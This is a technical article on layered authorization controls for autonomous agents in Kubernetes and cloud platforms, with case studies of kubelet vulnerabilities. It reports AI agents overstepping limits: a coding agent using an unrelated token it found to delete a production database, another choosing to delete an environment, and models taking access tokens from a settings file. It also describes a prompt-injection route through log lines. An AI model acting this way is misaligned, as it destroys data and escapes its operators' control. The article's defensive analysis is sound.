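# Layered authorization controls on what an autonomous agent may change in software infrastructure

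## How an infrastructure system decides whether to accept a change

Many companies run their software in rented cloud accounts or on clusters, which are groups of machines that one control system manages. Operators seldom log in to a machine to change something. They send a request to an API, a network interface for programs, and the system behind it makes the change. Automated programs use the same interface, and some are now built on large language models that read logs, diagnose a fault and apply a repair without waiting for a person. The system has to accept that repair and refuse a change that would take the service down, even when both come from the same program a few seconds apart.

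An operator can limit an autonomous agent's changes at two points. A resource-level permission allows an action on a kind of object, and the system checks it without reading the object's contents. Field-level validation reads the proposed change and rejects forbidden values. Kubernetes, the open-source system for running containers (packaged programs) on a cluster, is a convenient example because it has both layers and documents them separately.

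### Objects, fields and agents

Kubernetes keeps its picture of a cluster as objects. An object is one stored record of desired state, or in the words of the Kubernetes documentation a "record of intent": someone writes down what should exist, and programs called controllers work continuously to make it so. The usual object for an application is a Deployment. This one omits the labels that a real Deployment needs to find its own containers:

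```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: nginx-deployment
spec:
  replicas: 3
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: nginx
        image: nginx:1.14.2
```

Each named value is a field, and engineers refer to fields by their path. The field `metadata.name` identifies the object, `spec.replicas` sets the desired number of running copies to three, and the `image` field specifies the program to run, which here is version 1.14.2 of the web server nginx. Each copy runs in a Pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops. If one of the three Pods fails, the Deployment controller compares the desired state with the actual state and starts a replacement.

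Small edits to these fields can all be well-formed writes to the same object and still have very different effects. As Kubernetes' *Deployments* explains, a new image triggers a rollout, in which the controller replaces Pods a few at a time. If the new version number contains a typo, the rollout stalls and most or all of the old Pods keep serving. A change to the replica count triggers no rollout and creates no revision in the Deployment's history. Changing the count from 3 to 0 removes every running copy, and rolling back to an earlier revision does not restore the count, because a rollback covers only the Pod template.

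An agent is a program that decides which changes to make to a system. The Deployment controller is a conventional agent, and engineers can review the code that determines its decisions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how a language-model agent works instead. The agent receives a goal, then repeatedly reasons over the text in its context, selects a tool and its arguments, and observes the result, until it decides that it has met the goal. Each result goes back into the context, so anything a tool returns can influence the next call. The Kubernetes API server, which handles every read and write of cluster state, treats both kinds of agent alike, as clients with credentials.

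### The path of one write

Suppose a repair agent called `fixer` tries to upgrade `nginx-deployment` from nginx 1.14.2 to 1.16.1. The agent's identity is in the namespace `ops` (a namespace is a named partition of a cluster), and the Deployment is in `shop`.

The API server first establishes who sent the request. According to the Kubernetes overview of API access, authentication typically examines the request's headers, the client's certificate, or both. If authentication fails, the server rejects the request with status code 401. A program normally authenticates with a service account, a Kubernetes identity for programs. If the agent's token is valid, the server attaches the username `system:serviceaccount:ops:fixer` and a list of groups to the request, and the later stages rely on these. Those stages can't distinguish the agent from anyone who has copied its token, and such tokens also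 work from outside the cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*.

Authorization comes next. Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists everything this stage reviews. It includes the user, groups and any extra attributes from authentication; the verb, such as create, patch or delete; and the object's API group, kind, name and namespace. For requests that do not concern objects, the stage reviews the path and HTTP method. The repair therefore appears as "`fixer` wants to patch the Deployment `nginx-deployment` in `shop`". A patch that set the replica count to zero would look identical. The smallest unit that can have its own permissions at this stage is a subresource, such as the replica count reached through `deployments/scale`, but only certain parts of certain objects have one.

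The server may have several authorizers active. The most common is for role-based access control (RBAC), whose rules can allow requests but never deny them. The server checks the authorizers in order and applies the first decision to allow or deny the request. If no authorizer makes a decision, the server refuses the request with status code 403.

A write that passes authorization goes to admission control, the first step that reads the object itself. Mutating modules run first and may change the object, so the cluster may store something different from what the agent sent. For example, the optional AlwaysPullImages module modifies every new Pod so that the machine must fetch the image with valid credentials instead of reusing a copy left there by another tenant.

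Validating modules run in the second phase and can only accept or refuse a request. They receive the identity and verb from the earlier stages, the proposed object in its final form, and the stored object it would replace. The DenyServiceExternalIPs module, for example, needs the stored object to guard a field that can let whoever sets it intercept network traffic. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the module refuses any new value in that field, leaves existing values alone, and lets users remove them. It could not do this by checking only the new object, since an object that has held an address for years can look identical to one that just acquired it.

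The two stages also combine decisions differently. A request passes authorization once one authorizer approves it, provided that no earlier authorizer has denied it, but it passes admission only if no admission module rejects it.

The server also checks that the object is well formed. The Kubernetes overview places this check after all admission modules, while iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes* places schema validation between the two admission phases. The order matters little for an agent's permissions, because the check does not depend on who sent the object. Finally, the server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database. The Deployment controller then reads the new image name and starts replacing Pods without further approval.

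Read requests (get, list and watch) skip admission, so an operator can limit what an agent reads only with resource-level permissions. This gap matters because Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and permission to list Secrets reveals their contents. Some Secrets hold service account tokens, so an agent with only read access may be able to get another program's token and use that program's write permissions.

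### Two layers as two functions

*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a design proposal for Kubernetes, explains why the API server does not give the authorizer all the information about a request and decide once. Some requests carry no object. Decoding an object takes processor time and memory, so if the server decoded objects before checking permission, clients with no rights could overload it with large requests, a denial-of-service attack. Mutating modules may later rewrite the object several times, so an early decision could concern a version that the cluster never stores. The old object becomes available only just before the write. Passing the old and new objects to every authorizer, which may be an external service, would also slow requests down.

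Käldström's remaining reason is that authorization should be stateless, meaning that the same query against the same stored policy should return the same result, whatever the database holds at that moment. This makes results reusable. An API server that consults an external authorization service caches a positive result for five minutes by default. It can reuse "`fixer` may patch this Deployment" for the next patch because that result did not depend on the first patch's contents.

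Käldström writes authorization as a deterministic function of request metadata and stored policy. Validation fits the same notation:

```text
authorize : metadata × policy                  → {allow, refuse}
validate  : metadata × new object × old object → {accept, refuse}
```

Metadata here means the identity, the verb and the address of the object. The old object is empty in a create request, and the new object is empty in a delete request. Administrators also store validation rules, which the second line includes in its function. Mutation happens outside both functions and only determines which new object the second function receives.

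A write succeeds only if the authorization function returns "allow" and the validation function returns "accept". An agent can therefore make only the writes that both functions permit, and a new validation rule can reduce that set but never expand it. For example, an agent without permission to patch Deployments gets a 403 before any validation rule runs, even if its patch is harmless.

Suppose an administrator wants `fixer` to change image versions in `shop` and nothing else. No resource-level permission is that narrow, so the administrator must grant the right to patch whole Deployments, including the replica count, and then write a validation rule that rejects every edit except a change of image version. Käldström calls the first step "over-grant". If someone forgets the rule, or writes one that doesn't match the agent's name, the agent can make any edit the grant allows. The same proposal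 would let an authorizer attach a condition for admission to check later, so that one policy could cover both steps.

### Older principles and the confused deputy

The reasoning behind these layers is much older than Kubernetes. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which bear directly on agents. It also mentions controls based on content, such as letting a user see only the salaries under $15,000 in a file, but treats them as a research subject and leaves them out of its tutorial.

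Least privilege means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. An agent that restarts web servers in `shop` should have no rights over databases. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, which matters even when no one is attacking the agent.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. A rule in the API server covers an agent that calls the API directly with a stolen token, but the same rule in the agent's own tool code covers only calls made through the tool. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The five-minute memory described above is such a design, so if an administrator withdraws a permission at noon, the agent may in the worst case keep it until 12:05.

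The principle of fail-safe defaults is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that a request nobody thought about fails. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an error in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while an error in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. Kubernetes authorization follows this principle. Validation, in its common form as a list of forbidden values, does not, because a write that no rule covers passes. If an administrator misspells a namespace in a permission, the agent stops working and somebody investigates. The same mistake in a validation rule blocks nothing and produces no error message. This seems a good reason to keep the resource-level grant as narrow as possible, even where the validation rules are carefully written.

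A different kind of failure can occur even when every permission is set as the administrator intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

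In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Exceptions accumulated until the rule for opening a file needed fourteen boolean operators. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets for access to a named object. Users would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the user in the story would have had none for the billing file.

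An infrastructure agent with broad rights is in the same position as the compiler. If a developer without production access asks it to delete a production Deployment, the API server checks the agent's rights, and the request passes. Field-level validation alone does not fix this, because the metadata it reads contains the agent's name, not the developer's. Kubernetes impersonation, which Podala Narasimha recommends, is a partial remedy. The agent submits the request in the developer's name, and the server applies the developer's permissions.

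### Why a prompt is not an access control

Operators of language-model agents often put limits such as "never delete anything in production" in the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it starts work. Neither of the two functions takes the prompt as an input, so when the API server receives a delete request with a valid token, it decides based on identity, verb and object. If the model misreads or loses track of the instruction, no later stage will enforce it.

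An attacker can also cause this on purpose through prompt injection. The attacker places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material that the agent will retrieve. Podala Narasimha's examples are a log line, an annotation on an object, a field in a ticket and the description of a third-party tool. Suppose someone requests a page from the web server in `shop` and includes in the address a sentence telling maintenance software to scale the Deployment to zero. The server logs the address, and `fixer` reads the log while investigating a slow page. Its context now contains both the operator's instruction and the attacker's as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. The agent has become a confused deputy, and the attacker has taken the place of the user who named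 the billing file.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha concludes that "the model is not a security boundary" and that every control should hold even when an attacker fully directs the agent. This is a position paper without measured attack rates, so it does not show how often injection succeeds against a given model. A limit outside the model is justified even if injection rarely succeeds, because a single successful request can delete a database. The same limit also stops an agent that makes an ordinary mistake without an attacker involved.

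Prompts can still express wishes that neither function has the data to check, such as avoiding restarts during a customer demonstration, and a model that usually follows them will send fewer harmful requests. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that mechanisms for preventing mistakes are very useful but offer little protection if someone can deliberately bypass them. An instruction to leave production alone is such a mechanism, because the agent's token permits the same changes with or without it.

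## The PocketOS deletion: a token that could do anything

On Friday 24 April 2026, a language-model agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for managing reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions, but it had access to a token that could delete anything in the company's account at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

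Both companies published accounts within days. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's version, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's. The accounts agree about the request the agent sent, but disagree about what happened to the backups and whether customers could have created a narrower token.

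### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, the environment where developers try out changes before customers see them. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but according to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files.

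To do this the agent needed a credential, and it found an API token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a service, through Railway's command-line tool. The agent put the token in a request to Railway's API with this instruction:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

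In the API language GraphQL, a mutation is an operation that changes data. This one takes a single argument, the volume's identifier, which does not show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds, too short a time for anyone to step in.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms that the environments shared a volume.

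The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping clients rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Cooper told ABC News that his team recovered it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That figure excludes the wait before the two men spoke. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's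 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post from Crane dated 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference. Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree more substantially about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he quoted its documentation, according to which wiping the volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion cascaded and made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Either way, PocketOS could not see a recent backup or restore one without help from Railway's staff.

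### Which control would have stopped the call

Several things failed at once, and fixing each one would have had a different effect. The table shows how each possible change would have affected the request the agent sent, assuming everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Would Railway have deleted the volume? | Could PocketOS have restored recent data itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Token that permits only domain operations | No | No loss to repair |
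| Token for the staging environment only | No, if the volume belonged to production | No loss to repair |
| Token for the production environment only | Yes | No |
| Confirmation word required by the API | Probably, since the agent could supply it | No |
| Approval by a person through another channel | Only if that person agreed | Only if that person refused |
| 48-hour delay on API deletions | Not for 48 hours | Yes, within that time |
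| Recent backup outside Railway | Yes | Yes, up to the time of the backup |

Limiting the token to domain operations is the only change to the token that would certainly have stopped this call. Adding and removing domains doesn't require the right to delete volumes, so under the principle of least privilege the token should not have had that right. The API would then have rejected `volumeDelete` regardless of which environment the volume belonged to or what the agent had inferred about it.

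Crane wrote that Railway offered nothing of the kind and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each has full administrator powers. This is partly wrong, because Railway's *Public API Reference* already described, in August 2025, project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate: account tokens, which reach everything the user can reach; workspace tokens; project tokens; and OAuth, a standard through which a user grants specific permissions to an outside application. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of the four. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

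He also writes that "the right scope existed", which is harder to accept. Railway's *Public API* distinguishes account, workspace and project tokens by what they can reach, but the problem here was which operations the token allowed. Custom domains usually point to the live service, so the natural narrow choice for Crane's task would have been a project token for production. That token would also have reached the deleted volume. Railway's OAuth has finer permissions, but Railway designed it for applications that act on a user's behalf, and a developer who wants to script a domain change is unlikely to think of it.

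Customers had noticed the gap before the incident. When mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's support forum whether the API offered read-only access, a reply said that a token should inherit the access of the user who creates it. That suggests inviting a separate user with a lower role and creating the agent's token from that account as a workaround. Another customer later asked in the same thread for a read-only token to use with AI agents.

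Separating staging from production would also have helped, but only if the separation had applied to the credential. Railway lets customers divide a project into environments, and Abdelwahab says that an action in one does not affect another. But an account token covers all of them, and the agent's assignment to a staging task did not limit the token it found. Even without any change by Railway, PocketOS could have prevented the call by keeping production credentials off the machine where the agent worked.

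In other cases, too, agents have used credentials they came across. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and called the real-world impact minimal (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file behind a local government's property map and used them to access data that normally costs money (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

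This weakens one of Railway's proposed remedies. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through the company's MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI models and tools. The server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. He writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". But those limits apply only to calls that pass through the server. The PocketOS agent wrote its own request from the command line, and it could have done the same with the MCP server installed, as long as the old token remained on the disk.

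### Rules and confirmations

In its explanation, the agent quoted two of its rules. The first was never to guess. The second was not to run destructive commands in git, the version-tracking program for code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the second rule's wording did not cover it, although its intent did. A better rule would have named cloud resources and might have worked, but it would still have left the decision to the model. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

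Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. That last condition is essential, because if the API had only required the word DELETE, the agent would probably have learned this from the error message and could have added the word and tried again. An approval request sent to a person's phone is a stronger check, provided the agent cannot read the messages on it.

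### Why reading the request would have added little

If Railway had also had field-level validation, PocketOS could have blocked this call with a rule against deleting production volumes. A deletion has no new object to check, but the rule could have checked the volume's stored record instead.

A rule against deleting production volumes would have had to apply to everyone, though, because the agent held Crane's own account token and no rule could have singled out its requests. Crane could not have deleted a production volume either until he lifted the rule. If he could lift it through the API, the agent could probably have done so with the same token.

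The larger difficulty is that an administrator would have needed a rule for each dangerous operation, because the token allowed everything that Crane's account allowed, including the deletion of whole projects. Validation becomes useful once the permission is narrow. If the token had allowed only domain changes, for example, a single rule on the domain's name could have restricted it to test addresses.

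### Deletion that can be undone

Soft deletion marks an object as deleted but erases its data only after a set delay, during which the owner can cancel. Railway's dashboard already used soft deletion with a 48-hour delay, but the API operation erased volumes immediately.

Railway knew before the PocketOS incident that deletions through its API bypass the 48-hour safeguard. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a case from 13 April, eleven days before the incident, in which another customer's database could not start because two volumes were attached to the same location in its service. The customer tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one of them with `volumeDelete`, and chose the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API bypasses the safeguard and that the deletion was permanent, and did not mention a disaster backup. Railway did find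 a copy of PocketOS's data, after a post that millions of people viewed, so customers could hardly have relied on such a recovery.

A narrower token would not have helped antjanlaban, who was allowed to delete volumes in that service but picked the wrong one. Soft deletion makes this kind of mistake recoverable, so it complements permissions.

On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. It now delays the deletion of backups as well. Crane discovered the loss within ten minutes, so two days would have been more than enough time to undo the deletion. The agent's call would still have succeeded, and PocketOS would probably have been offline until someone restored the volume.

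The delay does not stop an agent from overwriting data inside a volume that still exists, or from copying data elsewhere. It also depends on a restoration procedure that works under pressure. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer describes accidentally deleting a development database and then reattaching its volume to a service. Railway's tool listed the volume as attached and ready but still showed a deletion date for it, and the customer could not access the files.

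Railway has changed less about the tokens themselves. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create them, and by August 2026 Railway was advising developers to choose the narrowest token that would work and to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. This advice is sound, but it leaves the choice to the customer. A feature called Guardrails lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it covered only creating public Railway domains and opening public network proxies, so it would not have affected a volume deletion.

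### An agent with its operator's permissions

The PocketOS agent found a token with excess authority in a file. An agent can also get excess authority directly from the person who runs it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported such a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

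Amazon disputed the account. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. But Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

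The two explanations are compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent working with an engineer's permissions inherits any excess. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. But the agent is still relevant, because the role determined only what Kiro could do. If the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro chose deletion from among the permitted actions.

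According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, and that users configure which actions it can take. The person whose permissions the agent uses is therefore also the person who answers the prompt or turns it off. After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person whose role neither the engineer nor the agent can fill.

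## The Kubernetes node agent: an early two-layer limit

Kubernetes once gave far too much authority to the kubelet, the agent that runs on each machine, or node, in a cluster. The kubelet starts the containers of the Pods on its node, reports on them to the API server, and maintains a Node object, the cluster's record of the machine. It is a conventional program, so there is little risk that it will do something destructive on its own. But it keeps its credentials on the node, and an attacker who takes over the node can use them to send any request the kubelet is allowed to send.

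### One role for every machine

In April 2017, Liggitt's *Scoped Kubelet API Access* proposed limiting what kubelets could access. In Kubernetes 1.6, then the current version, all kubelets shared a role called `system:node`. According to Liggitt, they could read and write every Node and Pod object in the cluster, and read every Secret, ConfigMap (an object that holds application settings) and record of persistent storage.

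A kubelet needs some access of each kind, since it cannot start a Pod without the Secrets the Pod uses. But the shared role gave every kubelet the same access, regardless of which Pods its machine was running. An intruder on a machine that served a public website could therefore read the database passwords of applications on other machines and alter those machines' objects.

The proposal added a special authorizer for reads and a special admission plugin for writes. Liggitt rejected separate RBAC roles for each node because they would have to list individual Secrets and ConfigMaps, and Kubernetes would have to keep rewriting large numbers of roles as Pods came and went.

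### Permissions that follow the Pods

The Node authorizer recognises a kubelet by its group, `system:nodes`, and by a username that includes the machine's name, such as `system:node:node01`. For most kinds of object, it applies the same fixed rules to all kubelets. For Secrets, ConfigMaps and storage, it checks a graph of the relationships between stored objects. If a Pod on `node01` uses the Secret `db-password`, the graph has a path from the node through the Pod to the Secret, so the kubelet on `node01` may read the Secret, but kubelets on machines without such a Pod may not.

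The Node authorizer fits poorly with the stateless model of authorization described earlier, because the same request can get a different answer after a Pod moves. It does fit if one counts the graph as part of the policy.

The first version still let a kubelet list all Pods in the cluster. Liggitt postponed restricting this because it required new capabilities in the authorization layer. A list request contains no object to inspect, but it can include a field selector, such as `spec.nodeName=node01`, which limits the results to Pods on one machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-4601* (2024) proposed passing these selectors to authorizers. The Node authorizer now lets a kubelet list or watch Pods only if the request includes a selector for its own node. This feature became stable in v1.34.

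Authorizers can rely on the selector because the API server applies the same filter when it handles the request. An older external authorizer that ignores selectors treats the request as one for every Pod, so it may refuse a valid request but will not grant extra access. But selectors work only for list, watch and bulk-delete requests, so they do not help with creating or updating an object.

A broader grant elsewhere can also undermine the Node authorizer. If the Node authorizer does not allow a request, the API server passes the request to the next authorizer, usually RBAC. Liggitt warned that clusters upgraded from older versions might still have the RBAC binding that gave `system:node` to all kubelets. Until an administrator removed that binding, RBAC would keep allowing the reads that the new authorizer was supposed to prevent.

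### Checks on what a kubelet writes

The admission plugin, NodeRestriction, lets a kubelet modify only its own Node object and the Pods on its own machine. It also prevents a kubelet from changing or removing its node's taints, which are marks that keep Pods off a machine unless the Pods explicitly tolerate them.

The rules for labels are more detailed. Labels are short key-value pairs that the scheduler, which assigns Pods to machines, can use to decide where a Pod may run. A kubelet may set labels that describe its machine, such as its operating system and processor architecture, and any label outside Kubernetes' own prefixes. It may not set labels that begin with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`, a prefix reserved for administrators, or most other labels under Kubernetes' prefixes.

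kakakakakku (2022) set up a cluster for trying out these label rules, with two nodes called `controlplane` and `node01` and with both layers switched on. Suppose the kubelet on `controlplane` adds the label `my-label=my-value` to its own Node object. The Node authorizer allows the request because kubelets may patch Node objects. NodeRestriction then compares the username with the object's name, finds that they match, and accepts the label because it has no reserved prefix. The API server stores the change.

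If the kubelet instead adds `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/my-label=my-value`, the Node authorizer again allows the request because it has no access to the label, but NodeRestriction rejects it. The table shows two more requests from the same kubelet.

| Request from the kubelet on `controlplane` | Node authorizer | NodeRestriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `my-label` to its own Node object | Allows | Accepts | Stored |
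| Add a label with the reserved prefix to its own Node object | Allows | Rejects | Refused |
| Add `my-label` to the Node object of `node01` | Allows | Rejects | Refused |
| Read a Secret that no Pod on its machine uses | Does not allow | Does not run | Refused, unless another authorizer allows it |

In the third case, the authorizer could in principle have refused the request, because its metadata includes the target object's name. But Kubernetes leaves this check to the NodeRestriction plugin, according to *Using Node Authorization*. If an administrator forgets to enable the plugin, every kubelet can modify every other machine's Node object. This is a realistic mistake, because Kubernetes v1.36 does not enable NodeRestriction by default, although an installation tool may.

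Both controls also depend on the kubelet's username. If a kubelet's credentials do not identify a particular node, the Node authorizer does not authorize its requests and NodeRestriction does not check them. An administrator then has to grant the kubelet permissions another way. If they use a broad RBAC role, the kubelet gets all of the role's access, and NodeRestriction still does not check the content of its requests.

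### Why each layer depends on the other

Liggitt considered using only one of the two layers, but authorization could not check the contents of a write, and admission could not restrict reads of Secrets.

The layers also depend on each other. The Node authorizer grants access to Secrets based on where Pods run, so a kubelet that can influence where Pods run can give itself access. Kubernetes' *KEP-279* describes such an attack. A company keeps the private key for its public website in a Secret and runs the web server only on machines with a certain label. An intruder on another machine adds the label to that machine's Node object, and the scheduler may then place the web server there. If it does, the Node authorizer correctly finds a path from the machine to the Secret, and the intruder reads the key.

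NodeRestriction's label rules block this attack only if the company uses the reserved prefix. If the company selects machines by a label of its own, such as `foo/dedicated`, a kubelet can still add that label to itself. The designers considered forbidding all labels except a fixed list but decided this would disrupt too many existing clusters.

A kubelet can run Pods from files on its own disk, without instructions from the API server, and it creates a mirror pod for each one so that other programs can see it. If mirror pods could refer to Secrets, a compromised kubelet could also gain access to any Secret by creating a mirror pod that named it, because the graph would then contain the necessary path. NodeRestriction therefore rejects mirror pods that refer to Secrets, ConfigMaps or service accounts.

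In June 2025, Zhang's security advisory *CVE-2025-4563* disclosed a gap in this defence. The gap affected dynamic resource allocation, a feature that lets Pods claim resources through separate objects. NodeRestriction checked a Pod's claims when a kubelet updated the Pod's status but not when the kubelet created the Pod. A compromised node could create a mirror pod to access resources the node had no right to use.

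At least one of the authorizer's rules explicitly assumes that the plugin is running. A ResourceSlice object has a field for the name of the node it belongs to. When a kubelet tries to change an existing ResourceSlice, the authorizer checks for a link between the object and the kubelet's node. A new ResourceSlice has no link yet, so the authorizer allows the kubelet to create it. According to the documentation of the authorizer's code, *package node*, the authorizer relies on NodeRestriction to check the node name.

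Käldström cites the "tight coupling" of the two layers as one reason to let an authorizer attach conditions to its decisions. The Node authorizer could then allow a ResourceSlice only if it names the right node, and administrators could not enable one half of the rule without the other. The present arrangement works, but the programmers who maintain it must keep two sets of rules consistent.

### When another controller completes the attack

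NodeRestriction checks what a kubelet writes, but other controllers then act on the stored object. Kubernetes' *KEP-1314* (2019) calls the resulting problem a confused deputy attack. Kubelets may not patch whole Pods, but they may update the `pods/status` subresource, and that update could also change a Pod's labels. Kubernetes uses labels to decide which Pods receive a service's traffic, so a compromised node could relabel one of its Pods to intercept that traffic. It could also make the Pod look like a surplus copy of an application, so that the application's controller would delete a legitimate copy. *KEP-1314* proposed to stop nodes from changing labels through `pods/status` and to limit the labels on mirror pods.

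A 2025 vulnerability worked similarly. Kubelets may create and patch their own Node objects but not delete them. Kubernetes' security advisory *CVE-2025-5187* explains how a compromised node could get around this restriction by patching the owner references on its Node object. Kubernetes' garbage collector automatically deletes an object whose listed owner does not exist, so an attacker could name a nonexistent owner, wait for the deletion, and recreate the Node object with different taints or labels.

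The authorizer was correct to refuse deletion and allow the patch. The fault was in NodeRestriction, which had no rule for changes to owner references until Kubernetes added one to fix the problem. Administrators who had enabled the OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement plugin were already safe, because it lets users change an object's owner references only if they have permission to delete the object.

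### One permission for health checks and commands

The kubelet also has its own HTTPS API, which monitoring programs use to read metrics and logs, and which the API server uses to run commands inside containers. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* describes how a kubelet can delegate the decision about each request to the API server. The kubelet sends the caller's identity, a verb, the node's name and a subresource that depends on the request's path, and the API server applies its usual authorization rules.

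A few paths, including `/metrics` and `/stats`, had their own subresources, while all others shared `nodes/proxy`. As Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) points out, a program that only read `/healthz`, a kubelet's health report, therefore needed the same permission as one that ran commands through `/exec`. Many monitoring programs had read health reports and Pod lists through a separate port that required no authentication. After Kubernetes disabled that port by default for security reasons, these programs moved to the authenticated port, where they needed `nodes/proxy`.

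Allowing only the verb `get` did not make the grant safe. A client can open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, with an HTTP GET request, and the kubelet authorizes that request as `get` even if the client then uses the connection to run commands. Security researchers demonstrated this in early 2026. Kubernetes reports that dozens of widely used installation packages grant the permission by default.

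An operator who granted too much access through `nodes/proxy` could not restrict it with a second layer. The Kubernetes project warns that requests sent directly to a kubelet bypass both admission control and the API server's audit log, so the API server would never apply a validation rule that blocks commands to those requests.

The solution was to define smaller resources. Fine-grained kubelet authorization appeared as an optional alpha feature in v1.32, was on by default in v1.33, and reached general availability in v1.36, where administrators can no longer turn it off. It changed the permissions for several read-only paths:

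| Path on the kubelet | Permission before | Permission now |
|---|---|---|
| `/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` |
| `/healthz` | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/healthz` or `nodes/proxy` |
| `/pods` | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/pods` or `nodes/proxy` |
| `/configz` (the kubelet's settings) | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/configz` or `nodes/proxy` |
| `/exec`, `/run`, `/attach` | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |

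The designers did not split the last row because an attacker who can already use `/exec` gains nothing important from `/run` or `/attach`. This seems a sensible way to decide how finely to divide a permission, since separate names are useful when someone might reasonably want to grant one operation and withhold another.

An RBAC role can refer only to the resources and subresources that the Kubernetes API defines. Before v1.32, administrators therefore could not write a rule that allowed reading the health report but not running commands. Separating these permissions required a change to Kubernetes itself. Developers had known about the problem for years, but the proposal dates from July 2024, and the change became generally available in April 2026.

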